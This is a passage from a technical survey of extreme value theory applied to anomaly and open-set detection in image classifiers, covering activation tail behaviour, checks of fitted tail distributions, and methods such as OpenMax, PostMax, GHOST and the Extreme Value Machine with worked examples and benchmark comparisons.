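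The overlap grows with depth. The version of VGG discussed here, an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers, takes images 224 pixels wide. Each position in its last convolutional layer depends on a window 252 pixels wide, and the windows of neighbouring positions are only 16 pixels apart. Even the windows at opposite corners of the 14 × 14 map share some pixels, although pixels near the centre of a window usually affect the activation more. The extremal index corrects for local clustering only if distant extremes are nearly independent, and a map this small may have no positions far enough apart.

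Positions can also have different distributions. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and convolutional layers usually pad the image's border with zeros. In a 7 × 7 map, 24 of the 49 positions lie on the border. Suppose that the border activations are exponential with mean 1, the 25 inner ones are exponential with mean 2, and all are independent. The probability that the maximum is at most 8 is then

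(1 − e^(−4))²⁵ × (1 − e^(−8))²⁴ = 0.630 × 0.992 = 0.625

The border hardly affects the result, so the map behaves almost as if it had 25 positions. Positive dependence reduces the effective number further. The approximation for normal draws was already imperfect with 49 independent values, and a trained map probably has fewer.

A maximum over a whole layer is taken from far more activations than a maximum over a single filter, but those activations are less alike. The last convolutional layer of VGG has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 activations, from 512 filters that respond to different patterns. A few filters with large outputs can determine the maximum on most inputs.

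### Zeros and ceilings

After ReLU, the minimum of a map is positive only if every position is. If each of 49 independent positions were positive with probability 0.9, the minimum would be positive on only 0.6% of inputs, and with probability 0.5 it would almost never be. Positive correlation between positions makes maps with every position positive more common, but a minimum that is zero on nearly every input is still little help in judging whether an input is ordinary. Measuring minima before ReLU avoids the problem. Some newer activation functions have a similar floor. GELU never falls below about −0.17, so minima taken after it cluster just above that value.

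ReLU affects maxima less, because it leaves positive values unchanged. But if a channel's activations are negative everywhere on 30% of ordinary inputs, 30% of its maxima after ReLU are exactly zero. No generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution can reproduce this spike, so the analyst has to count the zeros separately and fit a distribution only to the rest. ReLU also erases the differences between negative maxima, so an anomaly with a maximum of −5 and an ordinary input with a maximum of −0.1 both end up at zero.

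Saturating functions such as tanh instead impose a ceiling, but the sign of ξ still depends on the values that enter the function. If these have an exponential tail with mean 1, the output comes within s of its ceiling with probability √(s/2), which gives ξ = −2. Maximum likelihood estimates are unreliable at this value because they are known to converge only for ξ above −1. If the incoming values are normally distributed, the output approaches its ceiling so rarely that ξ = 0.

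A fitted extreme value distribution may have no upper limit even when the data do. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) studies a network's absolute error, which typically has an upper limit. Standard methods often fail to give a negative shape parameter for such data, so the paper derives an estimator for that case.

### Mixed classes

Ordinary inputs come from several classes, and a channel that detects fur will respond strongly to dogs and weakly to trucks. Suppose that a channel's maximum is exponential with mean 2 for one class, which makes up 10% of inputs, and exponential with mean 0.5 for all the others. Then

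P(maximum > x) = 0.1e^(−x/2) + 0.9e^(−2x)

About 5% of inputs exceed 2, and 69% of those are dogs, which make up only a tenth of all inputs. Above 3, the share of dogs rises to 91%, so a GPD fitted to this tail mainly describes that one class. The combined model assigns a probability of 0.025 to a maximum above 3, but the true probability for an input from any other class is 0.0025. A detector using the combined tail could therefore fail to flag a truck whose response would be normal only for a dog.

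Fitting each class separately solves this but leaves less data. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a threshold at the top 5% leaves 250 excesses. The 95% margin of error for a shape parameter near zero is then about ±0.12. ImageNet has at most about 1,300 images per class, which leaves at most about 65 excesses and raises the margin to at least about ±0.24.

Mixing light-tailed distributions can also produce a heavy-tailed one. If each input's maximum is exponentially distributed, but the rate varies between inputs according to a gamma distribution with shape α, then the combined maxima exactly follow a GPD with ξ = 1/α. A positive ξ estimated from all classes together may therefore reflect differences between inputs rather than a heavy tail within any class.

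### Tails in networks with random weights

Mathematicians have derived the tails of activations for networks whose weights are random. Such results come mainly from the study of Bayesian neural networks, which begin with a probability distribution over the weights, called a prior, and update it with data. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, consider a fixed input and independent normal weights. For ReLU and similar functions, they proved that an activation X in hidden layer ℓ is "sub-Weibull", meaning that, up to a rescaling of X,

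P(|X| ≥ x) ≤ a · exp(−x^(1/θ)), with θ = ℓ/2

for some constant a. The bound falls like exp(−x²) in the first hidden layer, exp(−x) in the second and exp(−√x) in the fourth, so it loosens with depth.

The proof tracks how the moments of X grow from layer to layer. For a normal variable, the k-th root of the average of |X|^k grows in proportion to √k. Each new layer multiplies the previous activations by new normal weights and adds the products, which contributes another factor of √k. After ℓ layers, the growth is k^(ℓ/2), so θ = ℓ/2. Max pooling and averaging do not change θ, so the result extends to convolutional networks. The proof also shows that activations in the same layer never have negative covariance. To illustrate the theorem, the researchers drew 100,000 sets of weights for a 100-layer network and found much flatter tails in the deeper layers.

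An upper bound alone does not show that a tail is heavy. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021) added a matching lower bound in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*. Both bounds have the form exp(−x^β · L(x)), where β = 2/ℓ for layer ℓ and L varies more slowly than any power of x. They simulated a network with four hidden layers of four units each, drawing its weights a million times, and plotted log(−log P(X ≥ x)) against log x, where the slope approximates β. Judged by eye, the curves matched the predicted slopes of 2, 1, 2/3 and 1/2.

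These tails are "heavy" in a weaker sense than in extreme value theory, where a heavy tail has ξ > 0 and falls like a power of x. The upper bound falls faster than any power, which rules out ξ > 0. The lower bound is positive at every x, so the activation has no ceiling, which rules out ξ < 0. If the maxima have a GEV limit at all, it must therefore be the Gumbel. For a tail of exactly exp(−x^β) the limit does exist. One sets

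x = (log n)^(1/β) + z · (log n)^(1/β − 1)/β

and x^β is then approximately log n + z. A single draw exceeds x with probability close to e^(−z)/n, as in the exponential case, so the maximum of n draws tends to the Gumbel distribution.

Convergence may still be slow. Even with unlimited data, a GPD fitted to the top 5% of values from the fourth-layer tail exp(−√x) would have a shape of about 0.22, falling to 0.16 for the top 1% and 0.12 for the top 0.1%. An analyst could easily mistake these positive shapes for evidence of a power law.

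The result also depends on the distribution of the weights. *Deep neural networks with dependent weights* (2022) proves that ReLU activations have power-law tails (ξ > 0) if the weights are heavy-tailed and dependent in a particular way. In very wide networks with independent normal weights, activations before the nonlinearity approach a normal distribution, but real networks may be too narrow for this. Wolinski and Arbel (2022), in *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*, passed one CIFAR-10 image through 100 layers with 10,000 random sets of weights. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, rejected normality for ReLU at widths of 10, 100 and 1,000.

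### Why trained networks can differ

The Bayesian results are for a fixed input and random weights, but a detector works with fixed weights and varying inputs, so the mechanism that makes the tails heavier with depth does not apply. A ReLU network with fixed weights is piecewise linear, so its activations grow at most linearly with the size of the input. If the inputs were normally distributed, activations at every depth would have tails no heavier than exp(−cx²) for some constant c > 0. Pixels have a limited range, so activations computed from them are bounded and ξ cannot be positive in the limit. But the bound may be so far above the values seen in practice that a positive ξ still describes the observable tail better.

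Training also makes the weights dependent. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard note that they are strongly correlated in practice, although they expect that their theory can be extended to correlated priors. Training can also greatly change the activations themselves. In *Massive Activations in Graph Neural Networks* (2024), activations were concentrated far more tightly around zero in an untrained graph network than in the trained ones.

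### Tails measured in trained networks

Dong and Hu (2016), in *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli*, measured the tails of activations in a trained VGG. They fitted GPDs to each unit's activations over many images and, separately, to the activations of all units in a layer on one image. They used 806 images from an experiment on monkeys and the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set.

The average shape for single units tended to rise with depth over the last four convolutional layers, although it was slightly higher in the second of the four than in the third. It was lower in the two fully connected layers that follow, where every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. The Bayesian tails, by contrast, get heavier with every layer. A likelier explanation for the rise is that units in later convolutional layers are more selective and respond strongly to only a few images.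 The shape was usually larger for one unit over many images than for many units on one image, so an estimate from one case should not be used for the other.

Dong and Hu also computed kurtosis, a measure of tail weight based on fourth powers. For single units in the convolutional layers, the estimate stabilized only with more than about 10,000 images, and in the first two fully connected layers it was still rising quickly. Kurtosis is a poor measure of such tails because, for a GPD with ξ of 1/4 or more, the true value is infinite and the estimate keeps growing with the sample size.

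In *Learning from Students*, Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted normal and Student's t distributions to activations in 30 networks, in order to design compact number formats. The t distribution usually fitted better. Its tail has shape ξ = 1/ν, where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. The table gives the average ν across layers, the ξ it would imply, and how much better the t distribution fitted than the normal, measured by the largest gap between cumulative curves.

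| Network | ν | Implied ξ | Advantage of t over normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.94 | 0.09 | −0.008 |
| MobileNetV2 | 8.22 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.57 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 3.51 | 0.28 | 0.029 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.111 |

The first four are image classifiers, and for three of them the two distributions fit almost equally well. Mistral-7B is a transformer language model, and a few activations in such models can be very large. The implied shapes are weak evidence about tails, because ν depends mostly on the middle of the distribution, where most of the data lie. Pooling can also produce a t distribution by itself, because pooled normal values have an exact t distribution if their variances differ between units in a suitable way.

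Neither study fitted a tail to the global maxima of feature maps, so anyone who builds a detector on those maxima has to check the fit for their own network and channels.

### Checking a fit

The check should use ordinary inputs held out from the fit, as *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models* (2026) does for GPDs whose parameters come from a neural network. Because those networks restrict ξ to between −0.5 and 0.1, the estimate cannot reveal a heavier tail, but a poor fit to the held-out data might.

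A quantile plot compares the sorted data with the values the model predicts for the same ranks. If the model is right, the points lie near a straight diagonal line. With 500 excesses and σ = 1, the model predicts a value for the largest of about 3.6 if ξ = −0.2, 6.2 if ξ = 0 and 12.3 if ξ = 0.2. When the data are on the vertical axis, points that bend upwards at the right-hand end show that the real tail is heavier than the model's. The last few points vary a lot by chance, so the plot needs a band showing how far they would stray if the model were correct.

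Plotting ξ against the threshold can also serve as a check. *Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis of Lead-Time Compositions* (2026), a study of how far ahead Airbnb guests book, uses eight thresholds from 60 to 270 days. With activations, the plot may not show whether ξ is level or drifting slowly. For the tail exp(−√x), ξ falls from 0.22 to 0.16 to 0.12 as the threshold rises from the top 5% to the top 1% to the top 0.1%. With 10,000 inputs, the standard errors at those thresholds are about 0.05, 0.12 and 0.35, which would hide the fall.

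Formal tests can miss errors in the tail. With 10,000 values, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects a fully specified model at the 5% level if the largest gap between the model's cumulative distribution and that of the data exceeds about 0.014. A model that is wrong only about the top 1% of values can't produce a gap larger than 0.01, so it will usually pass. Applying the test only to the excesses helps, but the standard cutoff is too lenient if the analyst estimated the parameters from the same data. Testing many channels can also lead to rejecting correct models, since about 26 of 512 would fail at the 5% level by chance.

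The better of two fitted distributions may still fit poorly, so comparing them does not show that either fits well. *PRIVET* (2025), a method for detecting generated data that lie too close to a model's training examples, fits both a Weibull and a Gumbel distribution to nearest-neighbour distances, keeps the one with the higher likelihood, and then checks the fit with separate tests.

The most direct check for a detector is to count false alarms on withheld ordinary inputs. Suppose the fitted tail has shape ξ = 0 and scale σ = 1, 5% of inputs exceed the threshold u, and the alarm is set 3.9 above u so that one ordinary input in 1,000 triggers it. The expected count among 10,000 withheld inputs is then ten. If the inputs are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution, and anything from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising. If the true shape were 0.2, the expected count would be about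 28, and if it were −0.2, about 0.2, so the check can reveal either error. It can't verify an alarm rate of one in 100,000, because the expected count among 10,000 inputs would be only 0.1. At that level the detector depends on extrapolation from the fitted tail.

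## Experiments with output scores: OpenMax and its successors

Extreme value theory came to image classifiers from biometrics. A face recognition system compares a new photograph with everyone in its database and returns one similarity score per person. Researchers used extreme value theory to judge from the scores alone whether the top-ranked person was the right one. Their method became the core of OpenMax, the first open-set recognition method for deep networks.

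### Predicting failure from a list of scores

Searching a database for one person yields at most one matching score and hundreds of non-matching ones. In *Meta-Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010) reasoned that this is too little data to model matching scores but enough to model the non-matching ones. If the top score is a true match, it should stand out from the rest. Their test takes the n largest scores, sets the top one aside and fits a Weibull distribution to the others. It predicts success if the top score lies beyond a chosen quantile of the fitted distribution. They leave the top score out of the fit because a true match would stretch the fitted tail and so look less unusual.

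Unlike a fixed threshold on the top score, the test adapts to each photograph. A blurred photograph may lower every score, but the right person's score can still stand out. For one face recognition algorithm, the test had an equal error rate of about 10%, compared with 20% for a fixed threshold. The group also used extreme value theory to combine several recognition systems, with a "w-score" that puts their outputs on a common scale (Scheirer et al., 2010, *Robust Fusion*).

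The fitted tail separated successes from failures, but its probabilities were not realistic. Scheirer and colleagues often got good performance with the quantile set at 1 − 10⁻⁸. If the fitted tail were accurate, that value with n = 75 would produce a false match in fewer than one in a million searches. A system with error rates near 10% is far less accurate than that, so the quantile is best treated as a setting to tune.

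### How OpenMax works

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, adapted the idea to classifiers. They use the whole list of logits, which they call the activation vector. Each class has a typical pattern of logits. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales. An anomaly may get a high logit for "hammerhead" without the rest of the pattern.

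The preparation uses only training images that the network classifies correctly. For each class, OpenMax averages their activation vectors and measures how far each image lies from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution to the η largest distances, where η is called the tail size. The result is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 with distance d:

W(d) = 1 − exp{−[(d − τ)/λ]^κ}

The shift τ, scale λ and shape κ differ between classes, and W is zero for distances below τ.

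For a new input, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top α of them. The class ranked i-th keeps a share ω of its logit:

ω = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · W(d)

Here d is the input's distance from that class's average. The amounts removed add up to the logit of a new class, "unknown", and softmax then runs over all the classes including this one. OpenMax rejects the input if "unknown" comes out on top or if the highest probability is below a threshold. (The printed algorithm has the exponential term in place of W, which would penalise inputs close to the average, but the text specifies the Weibull cumulative distribution.)

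Suppose a network has the classes dog, cat and truck, with average activation vectors (9, 4, 0), (4, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 9). Distances are Euclidean, α is 3, and every class has τ = λ = κ = 2. An ordinary dog photograph produces the logits (8, 4, 0) and an anomaly produces (8, 0, 4).

| | Ordinary dog | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability of dog | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Distance from the dog average | 1.00 | 5.74 |
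| W for dog | 0 | 0.970 |
| Revised logits (dog, cat, truck) | 8, 2.68, 0 | 2.83, 0, 2.67 |
| Logit of "unknown" | 1.32 | 6.51 |
| OpenMax probability of dog | 0.994 | 0.024 |
| OpenMax probability of "unknown" | 0.001 | 0.954 |

For the anomaly, dog ranks first and loses 2/3 × 0.970 = 65% of its logit. Truck ranks second and loses about a third of its logit, because its W is almost 1. Maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and energy cannot separate these two inputs, since both have the same three logits in a different order. OpenMax can separate them because dogs usually resemble cats more than trucks.

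The last steps are harder to justify, because they make the output for "unknown" depend on an arbitrary constant in the logits as well as on the fitted tail. Subtracting 8 from every logit the network produces would not change its softmax probabilities or any of the Euclidean distances. But the anomaly's logits would become (0, −8, −4), and OpenMax would give dog a probability of 0.75 and "unknown" only 0.20, because scaling down a logit of zero has no effect and scaling down a negative one raises it.

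### The ImageNet experiment

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network that classified about 57% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. They used all 50,000 validation images, plus 15,000 images from 360 categories the network had not been trained on and 15,000 "fooling" images. The fooling images are computer-generated patterns that people cannot recognise but networks classify with high confidence.

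With a tail size of 20, OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It handled 9,847 more than the unmodified network, which can't reject anything. AlexNet is a weak classifier by today's standards, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Also, half of the anomalies were fooling images, which OpenMax rejected especially well. Bendale and Boult acknowledged that OpenMax would probably accept an unknown class that differed only in fine detail from a known one, such as another species of shark.

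Larger tails made OpenMax better at rejecting anomalies, but tail sizes above 20 made it reject too many ordinary images. This is because a larger tail includes smaller distances, so W starts to rise sooner. Revising the scores of more than the top ten classes brought almost no further gain. A mixture of Euclidean and cosine distance did slightly better than either alone.

None of these tests replaced the Weibull curve with an alternative, such as a normal distribution or a simple ranking among the training distances. They therefore show that OpenMax as a whole beat thresholded softmax on this network, but not how much of the gain came from extreme value theory.

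### Whether theory supports the Weibull fit

Bendale and Boult justify their use of extreme value theory with an argument from Scheirer and colleagues' work on meta-recognition. Scheirer and colleagues imagine dividing the database into groups, called portfolios, and taking the best score from each. By the theorem for maxima, these best scores approximately follow a GEV distribution. The highest scores overall are the best of these, so they conclude that a GEV distribution should describe them too. They choose the Weibull type because most similarity scores have upper and lower limits. They also warn that it is not enough for data to come from a tail to justify using extreme value theory.

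The step from portfolios to the highest scores overall is weak. One portfolio may contain several of the highest scores while another contains none, so these scores are not a sample of portfolio maxima. Taking the largest values from a single sample is the peaks-over-threshold method, which requires a GPD. A Weibull curve starting at the threshold matches a GPD only when both are exponential (ξ = 0 and κ = 1). The GPD has an upper limit if ξ is negative, unlike OpenMax's curve, and a heavier tail than any Weibull if ξ is positive.

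Bounded scores do not guarantee a Weibull limit either. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), a work on evaluating search systems, notes that a ceiling on similarity scores implies only that the shape parameter ξ ≤ 0, which includes the Gumbel case. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) found a clearly negative shape, ξ = −0.39, for one collection of cosine similarities, but cautioned against assuming a pure Weibull model for every finite set of them. For maxima, a negative ξ corresponds to the reversed Weibull distribution, whereas OpenMax uses the ordinary one.

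Scheirer and colleagues also offered experimental support. On scores from two face recognition algorithms, the Weibull and reversed Weibull performed about equally well, and both beat the GEV. But the GEV family contains the reversed Weibull, so the GEV's worse results may only reflect the difficulty of fitting a more flexible model to 75 scores. The similar results for the two mirror-image Weibulls suggest that the exact form of the tail made little difference.

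Later tuning has moved OpenMax further from extreme value theory. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, tried tail sizes from 10 to 1,000 on nine combinations of ImageNet task and training method. The best size was never below 250, and for four of the nine it was 1,000. A "tail" of 1,000 covers over three-quarters of even the largest ImageNet class, and the limit theorem for excesses does not justify a fit to so much of the data.

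They also multiplied the training distances by a factor before fitting the curve, and found that factors between 1.5 and 2.3 worked best. A factor above 1 can compensate when new ordinary images lie farther from the class average than training images do. This correction is sensible, but it does not follow from extreme value theory.

Even with an exact fit, W would not measure how rare a distance is among ordinary inputs. Suppose a class has 1,000 correctly classified training images and a tail size of 20. An input at the median of the tail has W = 0.5, although only about ten of the 1,000 training images, or 1%, lie farther out. OpenMax does not multiply the tail probability by the share of images in the tail, here 20/1,000.

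Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits "open space risk", the risk of accepting inputs far from the training data. The proof uses only one property of the Weibull curve, that it rises with distance, so it would also work for other rising curves. The fit is best seen as a convenient way to put distances from different classes on a common scale. *MetaMax* (2022), which presents a later variant, accordingly calls this step "Weibull Calibration" in its subtitle.

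*GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), which Boult later co-wrote, reports that methods of this kind need extensive tuning and are sensitive to mislabelled training images, because a single outlier can dominate a fit to a few extreme distances. With a tail size of 20, one mislabelled image is 5% of the data. Using 1,000 images reduces its influence, but the fit then hardly models extremes.

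### Changing the representation

Other researchers kept a statistical model of ordinary inputs but changed what the network learned. G-OpenMax, introduced in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017), trains the network on artificial images labeled as an extra "unknown" class. CROSR trains a network to both classify and reconstruct its input, on the principle that it should reconstruct unfamiliar inputs poorly.

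*C2AE* (2019) also uses reconstruction, and its tail model follows the theory more closely. It does a proper peaks-over-threshold analysis, choosing a threshold with the average-excess method described earlier and fitting a GPD to the reconstruction errors above it.

In *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), Vaze, Han and colleagues collected published results for these methods on small benchmarks. In each test, the network trains on some classes of a dataset and the others serve as anomalies. The researchers also trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied images and a better training schedule. The last two rows of the table show its results.

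| AUROC (%) | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| OpenMax | 98.1 | 89.4 | 69.5 | 57.6 |
| G-OpenMax | 98.4 | 89.6 | 67.5 | 58.0 |
| CROSR | 99.1 | 89.9 | – | 58.9 |
| C2AE | 98.9 | 92.2 | 89.5 | 74.8 |
| Maximum softmax probability, better training | 98.6 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 82.7 |
| Maximum logit, better training | 99.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 83.0 |

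Over the six benchmarks in the full comparison, OpenMax beat maximum softmax probability by an average of only 0.3 points with the same type of network. C2AE did far better on CIFAR-10, but it changed the network and its training as well as the tail model, so the gain can't be credited to the GPD. Better training alone improved the results of maximum softmax probability by an average of 13.9 points, and switching to the maximum logit added another 1.7.

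Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting unknown ones. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition may therefore have come from better classifiers. They did not retrain OpenMax in the same way, so the table doesn't show that OpenMax would perform worse than the maximum logit on an equally good network.

### Comparisons on larger datasets

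In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) compared scores on the same networks. They trained one network on half the classes of ImageNet and another on half the classes of Places, a collection of scenes. The anomalies were random noise, images from the other dataset, and images from the unused classes.

On ImageNet, OpenMax did worse than maximum softmax probability in all three tests (an AUROC of 74.1 against 78.5 for the unused classes). On Places, it did better in all three (62.5 against 58.9 for the unused classes and 99.2 against 75.8 for noise). The Places classifier was right only 55% of the time, compared with 78% for the ImageNet classifier, which may explain why its softmax probabilities were so uninformative. Training the network with additional images from outside the known classes eliminated OpenMax's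 advantage on Places.

Roady and colleagues also plotted the features of a small network trained on handwritten digits. Anomalies gathered near the origin, where all features are weak, and rarely lay far beyond the known classes. OpenMax draws a tight boundary around each class, which protects mainly against inputs far out in feature space. If few anomalies lie there, the boundary helps little and may exclude unusual inputs that belong to the known classes.

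Results at strict thresholds are more favourable to OpenMax. Bisgin and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks and measured the share of known images that a system both accepts and classifies correctly when it lets through one anomaly in 1,000, 100 or 10. The known classes are dog breeds in both of their tasks. The anomalies include vehicles and food in the easier task, and are other four-legged animals in the harder one.

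| Task and score | AUROC (%) | 1 in 1,000 (%) | 1 in 100 (%) | 1 in 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier: maximum softmax probability | 88.1 | 7.7 | 31.9 | 55.0 |
| Easier: maximum logit | 96.9 | 14.2 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Easier: OpenMax | 92.0 | 27.9 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| Harder: maximum softmax probability | 77.3 | – | 18.9 | 44.0 |
| Harder: maximum logit | 85.2 | 4.3 | 28.0 | 50.1 |
| Harder: OpenMax | 75.9 | 8.3 | 17.3 | 41.6 |

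When the threshold was set to accept one anomaly in 1,000, OpenMax accepted and correctly classified about twice as many known images as the maximum logit in both tasks, although its AUROC was lower in both. In the harder task, this advantage was gone when the threshold accepted one in 100. The comparison also favours OpenMax somewhat, because the researchers tuned it for performance at such thresholds, while the maximum logit has nothing to tune. They did this tuning with known images and examples of other unfamiliar classes.

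Results on newer benchmarks vary widely. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, reports an average AUROC of 91.3 for OpenMax, compared with 95.5 for GRAM, which uses correlations between activations, and 79.4 for SCALE, which rescales activations. OpenMax's error rate rose from 32% on FPR95 to 71% on the stricter FPR99, while GRAM's rose from 14% to 23%.

OpenMax did poorly on medical scans. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) reports an AUROC of 52.6 for near anomalies, little better than chance, and 70.5 for far ones. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 97.7 and 100 on the same scans. The anomalies were therefore easy to detect from the network's features, but OpenMax missed information that a simpler distance measure could use.

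OpenMax has also fallen behind on OpenOOD, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Rabinowitz and colleagues reported in early 2025 that NNGuide led the benchmark's ImageNet ranking. NNGuide multiplies the classifier's confidence by the input's similarity to stored training examples, and does not fit a tail distribution.

### PostMax and GHOST

PostMax is a more recent method that does use a tail distribution. As *SmoothOperator* (2026) describes it, PostMax divides the maximum logit by the length of the feature vector, ‖f(x)‖, and passes the result through the cumulative distribution G of a fitted GPD:

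S(x) = G(maximum logit / ‖f(x)‖)

The GPD is fitted to correctly classified training images and is the same for all classes. Since G never decreases, it cannot reverse the order of two inputs, although it can give them the same score. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on that order, so apart from ties, any gain in them comes from dividing by ‖f(x)‖. The GPD contributes a score between 0 and 1, which may make a threshold easier to interpret.

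Whether the division helps depends on the network. PostMax assumes that anomalies have longer feature vectors than ordinary inputs. *COSTARR* (2025), which describes PostMax as the state of the art, objects that other researchers have found the opposite. Vaze and colleagues, for example, found that training lengthened the feature vectors of known classes more than those of unknown ones in their networks. Suppose an ordinary input has a maximum logit of 12 and a feature length of 30, while an anomaly has a maximum logit of 6 and a feature length of 12. The maximum logit ranks the ordinary input as more familiar, but dividing by length gives the anomaly the higher score, 0.5 compared with 0.4.

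GHOST, by Rabinowitz and colleagues, does not use extreme value theory. For each class, it records the mean and standard deviation of every feature among correctly classified training images. For a new input, it calculates how many standard deviations each feature lies from the predicted class's mean and adds up these distances. The score is the maximum logit divided by this sum.

GHOST (Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique) doesn't require choosing a tail size, and a mislabelled image affects a mean over hundreds of images less than it affects a tail of 20. The score doesn't convert deviations into Gaussian probabilities, so it can work even if features are only roughly normal. Rabinowitz and colleagues report statistically significant improvements over earlier methods on several ImageNet networks. GHOST has no Weibull curve, but it also differs from OpenMax in its features, distance and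 final score, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the tail fit.

The most recent comparison, *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026), combined five scores with five ways of training a network. It distinguishes scores that use the length of the feature vector (maximum logit, PostMax and GHOST) from those that do not (maximum softmax probability and OpenMax). The first group generally did better, except on networks that had learned to produce short feature vectors for examples of unknown classes. When those examples resembled known classes, training also shortened the feature vectors of the known classes, which made length misleading.

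The problem appeared on ImageNet but not on small CIFAR benchmarks, where the examples of unknown classes were less similar to the known ones. Adding a separate output for unknown classes avoided the problem, and combining this output with a score that uses feature length gave the best results. Two of the three scores in the stronger group, maximum logit and GHOST, do not fit a tail. The third, PostMax, does, but the fit does not change the ranking of inputs except for ties.

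## Experiments with distances between feature vectors

OpenMax measures an input's distance from a class's average, so it can misjudge a class that forms several clusters. Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this by using distances to individual training points. Two research groups have combined such distances with extreme value theory. One fits a distribution to the gaps between known classes, and the other fits one to distances within the training data or between a new input and the training data.

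### How the Extreme Value Machine works

Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, surround every training point with a region that belongs to its class. For each point, their classifier (the EVM) finds the τ nearest points of other classes and halves the distances to them. Each half-distance shows where a boundary midway between the two points would run. The EVM then fits a Weibull distribution with scale λ and shape κ to the half-distances. A new input at distance d from the training point gets the inclusion probability

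Ψ(d) = exp(−(d/λ)^κ)

This is the fitted probability that the boundary lies farther out than d. Suppose the nearest points of other classes are about 4 away and the fit gives λ = 2 and κ = 4. An input at distance 1 gets exp(−0.5⁴) = 0.939, and one at distance 3 gets exp(−1.5⁴) = 0.006.

The score of a class is the highest Ψ among its training points. The EVM assigns the input to the class with the highest score, or rejects it if that score is below a threshold δ. OpenMax fits only distances within a class. The EVM doesn't use those distances in its fit, so an inclusion probability of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine in ten such inputs belong to the class.

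### Dropping points and adding classes

Storing a curve for every training point uses a lot of memory and slows classification. Rudd and colleagues therefore treat a point as redundant if another point of its class covers it, meaning that the other point gives it a Ψ of at least 0.5. With λ = 2 and κ = 4, a point covers everything in its class within a distance of 1.82. Finding the smallest set of points that covers a class is too slow, so the EVM repeatedly keeps the point that covers the most uncovered ones. On ImageNet, it kept 16,309 of the first 64,817 points, or 25%. On a dataset of letters, keeping 10% of the points reduced accuracy from 96% to 92%.

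When the EVM reduces the number of training points it stores, the points it keeps must together cover all the training points. It therefore keeps any outlier that no other point covers, unless the user caps the number of points, although Rudd and colleagues expected it to select outliers late, if at all. Koch, Liebezeit and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines*, found this reduction sensitive to outliers. They proposed keeping a fixed number of points per class, chosen by the sum of each point's inclusion probabilities for the others.

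To add a class, the EVM fits curves to the new points and repeats the reduction, without retraining the network. Some new points may fall in what was empty space around an old point, making its λ too large. Koch and colleagues refit an old point's curve only if a new point is closer to it than the farthest of its τ nearest neighbours from other classes. Without the reduction step, this gives the same result as refitting everything. On a set of handwritten digits, 0.56% of points needed refitting when τ and the number of new points were both 5, but 99.5% did when both were 250. The method therefore saves little when τ is large.

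### The objection about gaps between classes

In *Extreme value theory for anomaly detection*, Vignotto and Engelke (2020) object mainly that the EVM favours isolated classes. If a class lies far from all the others, its points get a large λ, and the EVM accepts inputs from a wide area around them. But a large gap between two known classes doesn't show that no unknown class lies between them.

In the invented example below, one class has close neighbours (λ = 2) and another is isolated (λ = 10). Both have κ = 4, and all other training points are too far away to matter.

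| Input | Distance to nearest training point | λ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, class with close neighbours | 1.5 | 2 | 0.729 |
| Anomaly near that class | 3 | 2 | 0.006 |
| Ordinary, isolated class | 4 | 10 | 0.975 |
| Anomaly near the isolated class | 5 | 10 | 0.939 |

Plain distance wrongly ranks the anomaly at 3 as more familiar than the ordinary input at 4. The EVM ranks that pair correctly but wrongly ranks the anomaly at 5 as more familiar than the ordinary input at 1.5. Each method ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 75%. The EVM's approach helps if isolated classes are also more spread out, so that their ordinary inputs lie farther from the training points.

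Rudd and colleagues choose δ and τ by hiding some known classes and treating them as unknown. Vignotto and Engelke consider this misleading because they think known classes convey no information about unknown ones. That is too strong as a general rule, since a researcher can probably learn something about unseen dog breeds from the hidden ones, though little about vehicles. Bisgin and colleagues, one of whom had worked with Rudd on using the EVM for face recognition, share part of the concern. They suggest that it may be too difficult in general to use the distances between known classes to predict how unknown ones are distributed.

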